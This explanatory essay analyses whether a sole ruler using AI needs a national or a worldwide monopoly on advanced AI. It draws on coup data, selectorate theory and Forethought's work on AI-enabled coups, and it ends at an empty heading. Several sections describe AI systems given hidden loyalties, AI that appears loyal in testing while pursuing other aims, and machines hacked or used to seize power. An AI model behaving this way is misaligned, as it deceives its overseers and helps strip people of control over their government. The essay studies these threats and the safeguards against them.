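# Whether one-person rule through AI requires a worldwide or only a national monopoly on advanced AI

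## What one-person rule and a monopoly on AI mean

One-person rule means that a single person governs a country and nobody inside it can remove or overrule that person. Many rulers have claimed this power, but arguably none has fully had it, because every ruler so far has needed other people to fight, police, keep records, collect taxes and grow food, and those people can refuse. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can replace most of the people a state relies on for force, administration and research, does not exist yet, but it might end that need. A ruler with machines for soldiers and software for officials could perhaps govern against the wishes of nearly everyone in the country.

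People disagree about how much AI such a ruler would have to control. One view is that having dominant force inside a single country would be enough, whatever AI other countries had. The opposing view is that foreign powers with similarly strong AI would eventually weaken the ruler or bring the regime down, so only superiority over the whole world would make one-person rule secure. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean, and the question of terms is easier to settle.

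### Why rulers have needed other people

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the modern state by its means rather than its purposes. By his definition, a group of people is a state if it successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. Others may use force only as far as the state allows. Criminals and rebels use it anyway, but a state can survive this as long as its claim to be the only rightful source of force holds up.

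Weber stressed the word "territory". Some two hundred states each hold a monopoly on force within their own territory. Luxembourg, which could not win a war against any of its neighbours, has one as much as the United States does. In ordinary politics, then, a ruler's monopoly on force is national. In a fuller translation of *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defines politics as a struggle over power "either among states or among groups within a state". In these terms, the dispute about AI is whether a ruler could permanently win the struggle within the state without also winning the one among states.

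Weber thought that lasting rule needs an obedient staff and the material means of force and administration, such as weapons and supplies. The staff obeys partly because it believes in the ruler's right to command and partly for pay and honour, and he thought the fear of losing pay and honour was the decisive bond. He also described how monarchs built the modern state by taking the means of war and administration away from people who had owned them privately. By his time the soldier's rifle and the clerk's files belonged to the state. The ruler still had to pay or persuade the soldier and the clerk, whereas an armed robot would be both staff and equipment.

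Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) formally modeled the same dependence in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. Their model is known as selectorate theory. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, meaning the voters in a democracy or the officers and party members who install and remove leaders in an autocracy. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The leader divides a budget between public goods, which benefit everybody, and private goods, which go only to the coalition, and keeps the rest.

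In their example, a leader has $1000, which she could spend on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good. The switch comes at fifty supporters, where a private share is also worth $20. So a leader who depends on a few people buys them off, but one who depends on many has to govern tolerably well. The size of the selectorate also matters, because a supporter who deserts to a challenger has only a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. With ten places and a selectorate of 10,000, that chance is one in a thousand, so most supporters will stay loyal.

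To replace the leader in this model, a challenger has to pull away enough of her coalition to leave her with fewer than W supporters, and also has to assemble at least W of his own. If W shrank to zero, which is roughly what a complete machine workforce would cause, no challenger could meet the first condition, because nobody can have fewer than zero supporters. The leader would then have no reason to share the budget with anyone. This is one-person rule in the model's terms, but it is an extrapolation, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues designed the model for democracies, autocracies and monarchies, all of which have coalitions. The model also includes only a leader, a challenger and the members of the selectorate, with no foreign states, so a W of zero does not guarantee that the leader is safe from invasion.

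Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, criticized the statistics in the four scholars' later book, which credited the size of the winning coalition (W) with most of the effects that others credit to democracy. They argued that the method left out important variables and so biased the results. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use W to explain growth or corruption, but the more modest claim that every ruler has needed somebody's support does not depend on those regressions.

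*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would stop needing one if AI that follows their commands could perform the state's key functions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends this concern to established democracies. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky distinguishes between using AI to watch subordinates and using it to replace them. Watching has limits because officials whom the state still needs can push back. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected nepotism or embezzlement, but in 2019 local governments began rolling it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Maria Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance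 End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is more worried about watching alone. She counts officials who stall, leak and refuse among democracy's long-standing protections, and expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root them out.

The AI of late 2026 cannot replace everyone a ruler depends on. Gunitsky pointed out in October that engineers and data scientists have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems, and that they could delay an alert or degrade a camera feed without the ruler noticing. His essay offers no technical test of this argument, and he mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects full autonomy soon.

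Engineers look even more dangerous to a ruler under selectorate theory than in Gunitsky's account. Suppose a ruler needs twenty technicians and only forty people in the country can do the work. A technician who deserts then has an even chance of a place under the next ruler, compared with one in a thousand for the supporter in the earlier example. The Russian government's behaviour after February 2022 fits this. When IT specialists began to leave, it offered tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. Gunitsky's explanation is that a regime has to keep the whole pool of engineers because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

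### One-person rule and its neighbours

Ordinary dictatorship is a looser idea than one-person rule. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that political scientists commonly define authoritarian government by limited pluralism, limited competition or an executive that is not properly accountable. A government can fit these definitions even if a handful of generals can throw the dictator out. In the model's terms, a dictator whose W is ten still has ten people to fear. Nero was an autocrat, and he fell when the Praetorian Guard abandoned him for a rival.

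Rule by a small group is closer to one-person rule, and writers on AI often treat the two as one. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the probability that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate combines gut judgments with a simple model, and its uncertainty ranges are wide. It covers both a lone ruler and a committee of two dozen, whose members can still outvote or depose one another. A committee may give way to a single ruler if one member gets hold of the codes that command the machines.

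Rule by an AI is different from one-person rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that economies, cultures and states have served people because they needed people to take part, and that as machines replace people in each of them, humans could lose their influence without anybody seizing power. Like one-person rule, this process starts when institutions no longer need many humans, but it may end with no human in charge. One-person rule assumes that the machines do what the ruler wants. If an AI steered the ruler by choosing what the ruler saw, the ruler would be a figurehead, and the size of the ruler's monopoly would hardly matter.

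### What a monopoly on AI could be

A monopoly on AI can mean sole possession of the best models. A model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. This kind of monopoly can end if someone steals the model, if others independently discover how to build one like it, or if the developer publishes the parameters, which makes the model "open-weight".

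A monopoly on AI may instead mean sole control of the computing hardware and the armed machines. These are physical objects in particular places, so a government can guard, count and seize them. The software inside them may be ordinary.

Or they may mean only a lead, where the best developer or country is ahead of the next one by some number of months or some margin of capability. The others still have AI, but theirs is worse.

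An invented case shows how one person could rule through AI without a monopoly on it. President Maren governs a country of ten million. Her government uses an open-weight model about a year behind the frontier (the most capable systems that exist at the time). Any student in the capital can download the same model, so she has neither a lead nor exclusive control of it. But the student has only a laptop to run it on, while Maren's office controls every large data centre in the country. The drones and armed robots that have replaced the army and police also accept orders only from her. Across the border, a company owns the best model in the world, eight months ahead of anyone else's, but it has no weapons, and a small group of police officers could shut it down.

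Maren has a *national monopoly*, meaning sole control, inside one country, of the AI and machines that determine who wins a contest of force there. The company's director has a lead and sole possession of the best model, but cannot rule any territory. Maren does not have a *worldwide monopoly*, in which no other state or group anywhere holds AI able to resist the ruler's. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. Other countries could still have AI under a worldwide monopoly, as long as it could not hold out against the ruler's.

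Applying Maren's example to real rulers raises two complications, the first of which is rented AI. Gunitsky expects that most autocracies will have to rent frontier systems from abroad because they cannot build them, and he cites the giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police run on a rented model may face no rival at home and still not have a national monopoly, because somebody abroad can shut the model off. Maren is less exposed to this because she keeps her year-old file on her own machines.

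The other complication is that AI also helps the ruler's opponents. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) acknowledges that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but adds that it gives activists new ways to organise and expose corruption. That matters a good deal for now, because a strike can still stop a country. It would matter much less against a ruler whose machines did the work as well as the policing, so the definition of a national monopoly depends on who would win a contest of force, not on who has access to a chatbot.

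### Required for what?

The claim that one-person rule requires a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI leaves out what the monopoly is required for, and there are at least four possible answers.

Taking power is a contest with people and institutions inside the country, such as military commanders, police, courts and rival politicians. It may be over in days, and the forces already in the country decide it. Other states can warn, fund or shelter one side, but few could do much more that quickly.

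To hold power at home, a ruler must withstand mutinies, strikes, plots and disloyal engineers for as long as the rule lasts, and strength abroad cannot make up for failing to do so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that a state could win an AI race against every rival and still be unstable at home, because whoever controlled the winning system could turn it on the existing political and military leadership in a "snap coup". A country can therefore have a worldwide monopoly while its nominal ruler is very insecure.

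A ruler who wants to extend power abroad needs, almost by definition, an advantage over other states, though not always over all of them. Dominating one weak neighbour takes an advantage over that neighbour and whoever would come to its defence. Only a ruler who wants to command every country needs a worldwide advantage.

A yearly risk small enough for a dictator to ignore over a career would almost certainly end a regime meant to last forever. Suppose foreign powers have a constant 1% chance each year of bringing a ruler down. The ruler then has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, 37% of lasting a century and under 1% of lasting five centuries. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that most totalitarian regimes have survived only a few decades, so history offers little evidence about much longer rule. Rulers also die, so indefinite rule would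 need either a successor or AI systems that kept pursuing the dead ruler's aims.

The two sides of the dispute often answer different questions. Those who think a national monopoly is enough mostly have in mind the seizure of power and the years just after it. Forethought, for instance, treats control over the rest of the world as something that might follow a successful coup in the leading AI country. Those who think a ruler must outmatch the whole world tend to ask, as nonplus does, who ends up controlling the future. That question involves foreign rivals from the start, and one of the two most likely routes nonplus lists is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Both sides could be right about their own question. Maren might be able to take her country without anything from abroad but need far more than she has to keep it for a hundred years. The two sides do disagree about the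 period in between, when a ruler who has already won at home has to live for years or decades beside states whose AI is as good or better.

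## The argument that control of one country is enough

Soldiers, ministers and crowds have brought down far more dictators than foreign armies have. The argument for a national monopoly starts from this record. If machines did the work of the soldiers and ministers and could disperse the crowds, the ruler would be rid of the usual dangers, and the quality of AI in other countries would matter much less. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

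1. Dictators who are forced out mostly lose power to people in their own country.
2. Advanced AI can do the work of those people, so the ruler no longer needs them.
3. The ruler's AI only has to beat opponents at home, so it need not be the best in the world.
4. The ruler can stop opponents at home from getting AI and machines to match.
5. Foreign states seldom remove rulers.

If all five premises are true, a ruler with a national monopoly on advanced AI can govern alone, whatever AI other countries have. The premises about how rulers fall rest on decades of records, but those about AI rest mostly on reasoning about what machines that do not exist yet could do.

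### 1. Rulers fall mostly to people in their own country

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or stepped down by agreement.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
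| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A coup here means that members of the elite or the military forced the leader out or threatened to. Assassinations are killings that were not part of an organised attempt to take over, and foreign interventions include defeats in war. So foreign states account for about one removal in nineteen, and people inside the country carried out nearly all the rest.

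Other counts give different totals but also put coups well ahead. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, an unpublished manuscript, uses a database of political leaders called Archigos, in which coups make up more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. It also cites a dataset by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne with 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. These numbers differ widely, presumably because researchers disagree about what counts as a coup and who counts as a leader, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

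These are counts of leaders, and a leader can fall while the regime carries on, as when one general replaces another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a separate dataset of regimes for this reason. It records the start and end dates of every autocratic regime that broke down between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, and whether a coup, an uprising or a lost election ended it. The count of leaders is more useful for studying one-person rule, because a ruler loses one-person rule when his own party replaces him, even if the party stays in power.

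A more serious problem is that a foreign government can support a coup without sending troops. In 1963 South Vietnamese generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem after American officials let them know that Washington would not stand in their way. An ordinary count lists his fall as a coup, although American policy contributed a lot to it. Archigos codes removals with and without foreign support separately, but the table of routes above does not. Foreign states therefore probably contributed to more than 5% of these removals.

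Diem's fall also supports the argument, though, because the United States relied on South Vietnamese generals to remove him. If his army had consisted of machines that obeyed only him, American officials would have had no generals to encourage and would have had to choose between tolerating him and attacking him. Replacing the people a ruler depends on at home would therefore protect him against some foreign threats too.

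### 2. AI can replace the people a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes in detail how this could happen. It considers only AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

Forethought calls one of these risks singular loyalty. A ruler has to keep earning the loyalty of human soldiers, and some will still refuse an illegal order. Machines could be more obedient, even without a conspiracy to make them so. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys military robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and the generals are in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both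 the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, including an order that starts a coup.

A ruler who needed some human accomplices to seize power could later replace them, including his closest allies, with machines. Strikes would also stop working if machines could do the strikers' jobs, though that depends on cheap robots as well as capable software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots would still need much technical progress to match people at every task.

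Accomplices who understand that the ruler plans to replace them with machines have a strong reason to refuse. In selectorate theory's terms, he is asking them to join a winning coalition that he plans to shrink to zero. A general who expects a robot to replace him in two years may prefer to stop the coup now. But he may not foresee this, and if he does, he still has to find others who do. If the robots arrive in small batches, each with a plausible military purpose, the generals may never have a good moment to act together.

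The other danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's to design weapons, find weaknesses in computer systems and plan their political strategy. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of an AI worker, which could do the work of five to fifty billion people because they never sleep. The estimate assumes that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain, an efficiency nobody has achieved. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because different groups could keep one another in check.

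### How much of the army a ruler must automate

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson explained why to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own countrymen, and each wants to be on the winning side, so they go along with whoever they expect to win. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers start to believe the announcement and join the coup, which makes the announcement true.

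Davidson thinks that a tenth of an automated force would be enough, provided the other nine tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A human battalion that stays in its barracks is guessing what the other battalions will do, so a radio broadcast can sway it, whereas a machine would stay there because somebody had designed it to. If the designers had made the nine tenths defend the legal government instead, the tenth loyal to the coup leader would lose, whatever was broadcast. Much of the outcome of a coup would therefore depend on decisions that engineers and procurement officials had made years earlier.

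### Why a head of state has the shortest path

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that their account of the danger applies to both democracies and autocracies, since someone could use advanced AI to seize power over either. Only their proposed safeguards are specific to democracies. But countries start from different positions. Davidson told Filan that soldiers in the United States are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be, so a president would find it very hard to get their help with a coup. An automated army would remove that obstacle. He thinks the leaders of China and Russia are already at least halfway to one-person rule, and he sees few good ways of stopping them from going further. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

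In either kind of country, whoever already leads the state probably has the shortest path to one-person rule. A head of state commands the armed forces and can openly ask for machines that obey the commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company would have to give the machines a hidden loyalty, which someone might find five years later with a better test. That loyalty would also have to carry over into the AI systems that military contractors build, likely hundreds of them for different equipment, and Davidson does not know whether that is possible. A company boss or a foreign government may find it easier to win over the head of state than to build a rival force.

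A head of state also gains power whenever the office expands in ordinary ways. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says American executive authority has grown under presidents of both parties, partly because of new technology. The telegraph and the railway let a central government control distant places, and computers made the modern administrative state possible. Courts and legislatures can push back, but they take months or years, and by then it may be too late to reverse what the executive has done.

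Rich, stable democracies almost never have military coups, in which officers seize the capital. Less rare are what scholars call executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, though observers widely considered it authoritarian by 2020. Its leader had gone to prison before winning office, so the process was neither quick nor certain. A leader who follows this route needs an army only near the end, when protesters are in the streets and soldiers must decide whether to clear them. Obedient machines would help him most at that point.

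### Whether the machines would stay loyal

The machines might only seem loyal. AI safety researchers worry that an AI system could behave as its makers want during testing while pursuing other aims. A ruler who gave such a system command of the army might win the coup and then lose the country to the system. Davidson thinks the coup would still go ahead, because the ruler would not know the system was disloyal. He is probably right, but the result would be rule by an AI rather than one-person rule. A ruler who did suspect the machines would have to keep human soldiers to guard against them, and so would again depend on people.

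Some military governments have failed because they needed other people's cooperation to run the country. Davidson mentions one in Ghana, where officers took power but became so unpopular across society that they handed it back to a more democratic government. To end this dependence, advanced AI would have to replace the people who keep the country running, which is a much larger job than replacing a few battalions. A ruler might therefore be able to take power with AI some years before being able to govern without the population's cooperation, and would be exposed to strikes and quiet non-cooperation in between.

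### 3. The AI has to beat opponents at home

President Maren, the invented ruler whose AI is a year behind the frontier, has neighbours with better AI. A numerical example of a fight shows why this may not matter inside her country.

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple rule for battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. The strength of a force is

S = q × N²

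where N is the number of units and q is the quality of each one. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose Maren has 10,000 armed machines, each with a quality of 1. Rebels have captured 500 of the same machines and installed the best foreign software on them, which makes each one four times as effective. Maren's strength is 1 × 10,000², or 100 million, and the rebels' is 4 × 500², or 1 million. She is a hundred times stronger, even though their AI is better.

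Now suppose a neighbouring state also has 10,000 machines, all with the better software. Its strength is 4 × 10,000², or 400 million, which is four times Maren's. She would lose a war against this neighbour but could still crush the rebels. As long as the neighbour stays out, who governs her country depends only on how her machines compare with the rebels' 500.

Even with the better software, the rebels would need 5,000 machines to match her. If they had only 500, their software would have to make each machine 400 times as effective as one of hers. Lanchester's rule is crude, and real battles often depart from it, but the conclusion does not depend on the rule being exact. A year's lead in software would have to make an enormous difference to offset a twentyfold shortage of weapons.

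Davidson told Filan that a head of state who gets an army of loyal robots would not need a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. The robots would only have to be good enough to do what soldiers do.

Besides beating her opponents, however, Maren's AI must be able to run an army and an administration with few people, which no AI can do yet. If a foreign company builds the first model that can, Maren, who is a year behind, will have to wait about a year for hers. This delays one-person rule but does not prevent it. During that year, her neighbours may already have automated armies while hers still depends on human officers. Like past rulers, she would then have to fear nervous officers with foreign friends.

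A ruler who cannot build AI might also buy it. Davidson considered whether AI companies could refuse to sell to countries where a coup seemed likely. He thought this would only delay access, because China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that wanted it. A second seller would also weaken any threat to cut off a ruler's access.

### How better AI abroad could still decide a fight at home

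Foreign AI could affect the domestic contest without foreign soldiers crossing the border if it helped opponents take over the ruler's machines. In the example, suppose the rebels use a foreign model to break into Maren's systems, and every machine they seize then runs the better software. If they seize 3,000, she has 7,000 left and they have 3,500. Her strength is 7,000², or 49 million, and theirs is 4 × 3,500², also 49 million. The rebels therefore match her strength by seizing less than a third of her force, without building any more machines.

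Forethought discusses hacking as a way to stage a coup, and the same reasoning applies to removing a ruler who has already succeeded. If one AI project designs most of a country's military systems, they may share the same flaws, and an attacker could then use a few flaws to break into most of them. The simplest way to make every machine obey one person is to run them all on one model with one chain of command, but this also makes a single break-in very dangerous to the ruler. The ruler could use several unrelated systems instead, but would then need people or other AI systems to manage each one.

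The claim that only domestic opponents matter is sound for fights between machines but weaker for attacks on software. Maren can defend against such attacks by keeping her machines off public networks, finding flaws with her own AI before others do, and holding some forces in reserve that share no software with the rest. Whether that works for a ruler a year behind the frontier is hard to say, because it depends on whether year-old AI can find and repair most of the flaws that newer AI can exploit, and on how many of those flaws outsiders can reach. Military systems were already vulnerable to cyberattack before advanced AI, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note, but they were not autonomous or widespread enough for an intruder to seize a country with them.

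### 4. The ruler can keep opponents from matching the machines

Maren cannot have a monopoly on models, because hers is open-weight and no government can delete every copy. Even where the best models are secret, open-weight ones follow after some delay. Her police could arrest people for possessing a model, as governments have arrested people for possessing books, but some people would keep their copies anyway.

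Forethought expects access to the best AI to become more concentrated. Training costs are rising, a government may merge its AI companies into a single project, and the first company to automate its own research could get far ahead of the others. As of April 2025, only three companies had ever held the top score on one demanding science test for AI. This concentration may help the ruler of the country where those companies are, but it does not help Maren, who has no such company and whose opponents can download any AI that she can.

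The ruler can control the hardware. If her data centres can run a million copies of the model at once, and a student's laptop can run one copy slowly, she has at least a million times as much of its labour. Forethought warns in its appendix that AI can remain dangerous in a few hands even if everybody has access to the model, as long as the computing power to run it well is highly concentrated. Opponents who pooled a thousand laptops would still be far behind. They might instead rent computing power abroad, but she could block much of that by restricting the country's internet connections, at some harm to businesses.

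Armed machines are even easier to monopolise, because opponents cannot simply install their own AI on them. Filan suggested that people willing to break the law might replace the ruler's AI with their own. Davidson doubted this, because the government owns the military robots and decides what software they run. An opponent's AI, however capable, could analyse and recommend, but it would lack an automated government office's legal power to give orders.

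### The opponents who own hardware

A domestic company with its own data centres and robot factories, or a general who controls a third of the drones, could be a more serious rival to Maren than the student. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research, then its factories, and builds a huge stock of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make small armed drones and takes over the state.

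For this reason a national monopoly has to cover more than weapons. Forethought recommends that overseers focus more on what a factory could produce than on its intended use, since a factory for ordinary drones might switch quickly to armed ones. A sole ruler would have to apply the same rule to everyone else in the country, which would mean commanding the armed machines, controlling the large data centres, and controlling robot and drone factories enough to stop anyone from converting them. Ordinary models could circulate freely. Such a monopoly might be expensive, because robots and data centres would also make the country rich, and private owners would invest less if the state could seize everything. The ruler could let companies run the factories while AI inspectors watched them. Davidson raised the possibility that a country could keep markets and dispersed economic decisions while AI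 systems loyal to one person controlled the important points, but he had not thought much about whether it would work.

Control of hardware also affects how strong domestic opponents' AI could be in the leading country. Maren's opponents at home have nothing close to frontier AI, but the companies that build the frontier models are in the United States. The potential domestic opponents of a president who wanted one-person rule there would therefore include the companies with the best AI in the world. The president would have an army and the companies would not, at least at first. But if the companies' AI could design weapons or break into military systems, it would be too dangerous for the president's AI to be a year behind theirs. A national monopoly in the United States therefore probably requires control of the frontier, although this still would not be a worldwide monopoly, since other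 countries could have strong AI of their own.

### Safeguards that could deny a ruler the monopoly

Whether a ruler gets a national monopoly also depends on the safeguards others put in place beforehand. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy their AI from several independent developers. Davidson suggested to Filan that every robot could carry systems from two companies, one to control it and the other to shut it down, so that a president could not seize power by winning over one company. Large groups of machines could also need approval from several officials before acting.

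If a country did all this, its head of state would have the machines but no monopoly on them. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to power. Some would be harder to remove than others. For example, a government cannot change a company's contract on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share in decisions. The safeguards also have to be in place before the machines are, and a war scare could lead a country to skip them.

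In an established autocracy there may be nobody to insist on safeguards. Davidson hoped that other people who still had some power in such countries would see the danger early enough to outmanoeuvre the leader, but he did not sound confident. So this premise looks strongest in countries that already have a dictator, where AI might complete a concentration of power that began long before it. It is weaker in democracies, where much depends on laws and contracts that people could still write.

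### 5. Outsiders seldom act

Foreign intervention removed 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's count. Geddes and colleagues' data contain 4,587 country-years, one for each year a country spent under an autocratic regime. Dividing the 16 foreign removals by 4,587 gives a yearly risk of about 0.35%, compared with about 6.6% for all 303 removals. These figures are approximate because the two datasets do not cover exactly the same countries and years.

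On past figures, a dictator who eliminated every domestic threat and faced only the foreign one would cut the yearly risk of losing power from 6.6% to 0.35%, about a nineteenth. The chance of lasting ten years would rise from about even to 97%. This is the strongest numerical support for the view that control of one country is enough, and it explains why people who study coups pay so little attention to invasions.

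But removing one threat to a dictator can make others more likely, just as curing heart disease would lead to more deaths from cancer because more people would live long enough to get it. For most of the period Svolik studied, a foreign government that disliked a dictator could wait for a coup, encourage one, or shelter the exiles who were planning it. Maren's neighbours would have none of these options. Some would give up and trade with her, but others might turn to sabotage or war. The 0.35% comes from a period when dictators faced threats from their own soldiers, and it may be too low for a world where they do not.

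Most of the dictators that foreign governments dealt with in the past also threatened few people outside their borders. A ruler with an automated army may look more dangerous, partly because nobody inside the country could stop him from using it. Davidson thinks a country might become more aggressive after an AI-enabled coup, since it would lose the checks and interests that used to moderate its foreign policy. In that case its neighbours would have a better reason to act than they had in most of the 303 cases.

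If the yearly risk from abroad rose tenfold, to 3.5%, Maren's chance of lasting ten years would fall to 70%, and her chance of lasting thirty years to about 35%. She would still do better than the average dictator of the last century, but she would be far from secure. Those who think foreign AI powers would check the ruler are in effect claiming that the risk would rise at least this much.

Other states might not invade a country with an automated army, because their losses would be heavy and might keep growing as the ruler built more machines. A stronger state might even prefer a neighbor with a single ruler it could bargain with. Davidson said that the dictator of a weaker country who struck a deal with a country such as the United States might be able to stay in power permanently, although the United States would have much of the hard power. This ruler would have no lead over any other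 country and would depend on a foreign patron that could withdraw its support. It would still be one-person rule, because nobody inside the country could overrule the ruler, though the patron might be able to.

### Which tasks the argument covers

The argument is most convincing about taking power, because a would-be ruler can do that without having better AI than other countries or a full monopoly on models. The main exception is a country whose own companies build the frontier models, where the would-be ruler may have to control those companies first.

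The argument also covers holding power at home, on the added conditions that the machines stay loyal and the ruler keeps control of the hardware and keeps intruders out of it. If foreign states remain as reluctant to intervene as they were between 1946 and 2008, a ruler who meets these conditions could expect to stay in power for the rest of a normal career.

None of the five premises is about extending power abroad, where the ruler's machines would face foreign machines that played no part in the domestic contest. The premises also don't establish that the ruler could stay in power indefinitely. Even if the risk of foreign removal stayed at 0.35% a year, the chance of avoiding it would be about 70% over one century and about 17% over five.

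## The argument that rival AI powers abroad would check or remove the ruler

President Maren, the invented ruler with year-old AI, can beat anyone inside her country. She would still lose a war against the neighbour whose machines run better software. People who think one-person rule needs a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI expect that neighbour, or some other foreign power, to bring her down in the end. It would not have to invade. It could also help her opponents, give them stronger AI, or break into her machines from outside. The argument needs three premises:

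1. Some rival AI power, meaning another state with AI at or near the frontier, is able to act against the ruler.
2. That state wants to act.
3. Its action works.

Rival powers that are able to remove a ruler may not want to. For most of the past eighty years the United States could have overthrown the government of almost any small country, but it left most of them alone. The argument also requires rivals to be both able and willing to remove the same ruler at the same time, and the rulers who are easiest to remove are often the ones nobody abroad much wants to remove.

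### Which states could act

Only two countries have large amounts of the computing power that trains and runs AI. Adam Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) Middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope to gain an advantage in some part of the industry, but Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI stays this expensive and begins to improve itself.

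By these figures, a ruler of almost any country other than the United States or China would face two foreign states with far more AI. A ruler of China would face one much stronger rival. A ruler of the United States would face no stronger rival, since all other countries together have about a third as much computing power. Computing power is not the same as armed force, and a country with nuclear weapons can threaten any ruler, whatever AI it has. But if "able to act" means having better AI than the ruler, the premise is true for most rulers and false for a ruler of the United States, who would matter most to other countries.

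Segal points out that the private companies that build frontier models could also cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute, even if no foreign government decided to intervene.

### Whether they would want to act

The best evidence on why powerful states try to overthrow foreign governments comes from the Cold War. For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used archives, including documents she got declassified, to identify all American attempts between 1947 and 1989, of which 64 were covert and 6 overt. According to a review of the book by Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) in *Roundtable 13-3*, O'Rourke thinks a state will try only if it has a lasting policy conflict with the other government and there is a plausible alternative government inside the target country.

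A ruler can avoid a lasting conflict over policy without giving up any power at home. During the Cold War the United States cared more about whether a government took its side than about how that government treated its people. In 1954 it overthrew an elected government in Guatemala, and a military regime followed. It later supported coups in Brazil, Bolivia and Chile. If Maren sells her neighbour what it wants and stays out of its alliances, the neighbour may not care that nobody in her country can overrule her.

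Maren is also harder to remove because her neighbour would need a new government to put in her place. An ordinary dictator has generals and ministers who could take over, and foreign governments can get to know them. Maren has replaced hers with machines, so her neighbour would have to rely on exiles, whose support inside the country is hard to judge.

Foreign states also rescue rulers. In 1964 French paratroopers restored President Léon M'ba of Gabon within days of a coup. Russian air power helped keep Bashar al-Assad in control of much of Syria from 2015 until rebels drove him out in December 2024. Most governments will deal with whoever controls the capital, because they need somebody to sign agreements and protect their citizens. In 2019 the United States instead recognised Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president and backed an uprising, but the army stayed loyal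 to President Nicolás Maduro and it failed.

Seven years later American forces did remove Maduro, but Washington chose to work with his government. According to The American Conservative's *Trump Risks It All on Regime Change Abroad* (2026), the United States replaced him with his more cooperative vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, and passed over the opposition leader, María Corina Machado. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that former Maduro officials were still running the country and that President Trump had told Machado not to return. In its view, he feared she would disrupt the continuity he wanted.

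However, Maduro's capture shows that concessions don't always protect a ruler. He had offered to open Venezuela's oil and gold projects to American companies and to cut contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms. Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (2025), called this arguably the most generous offer an adversary had made to an American government in decades. The people in Washington who wanted him gone still prevailed.

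### What acting costs the foreign state

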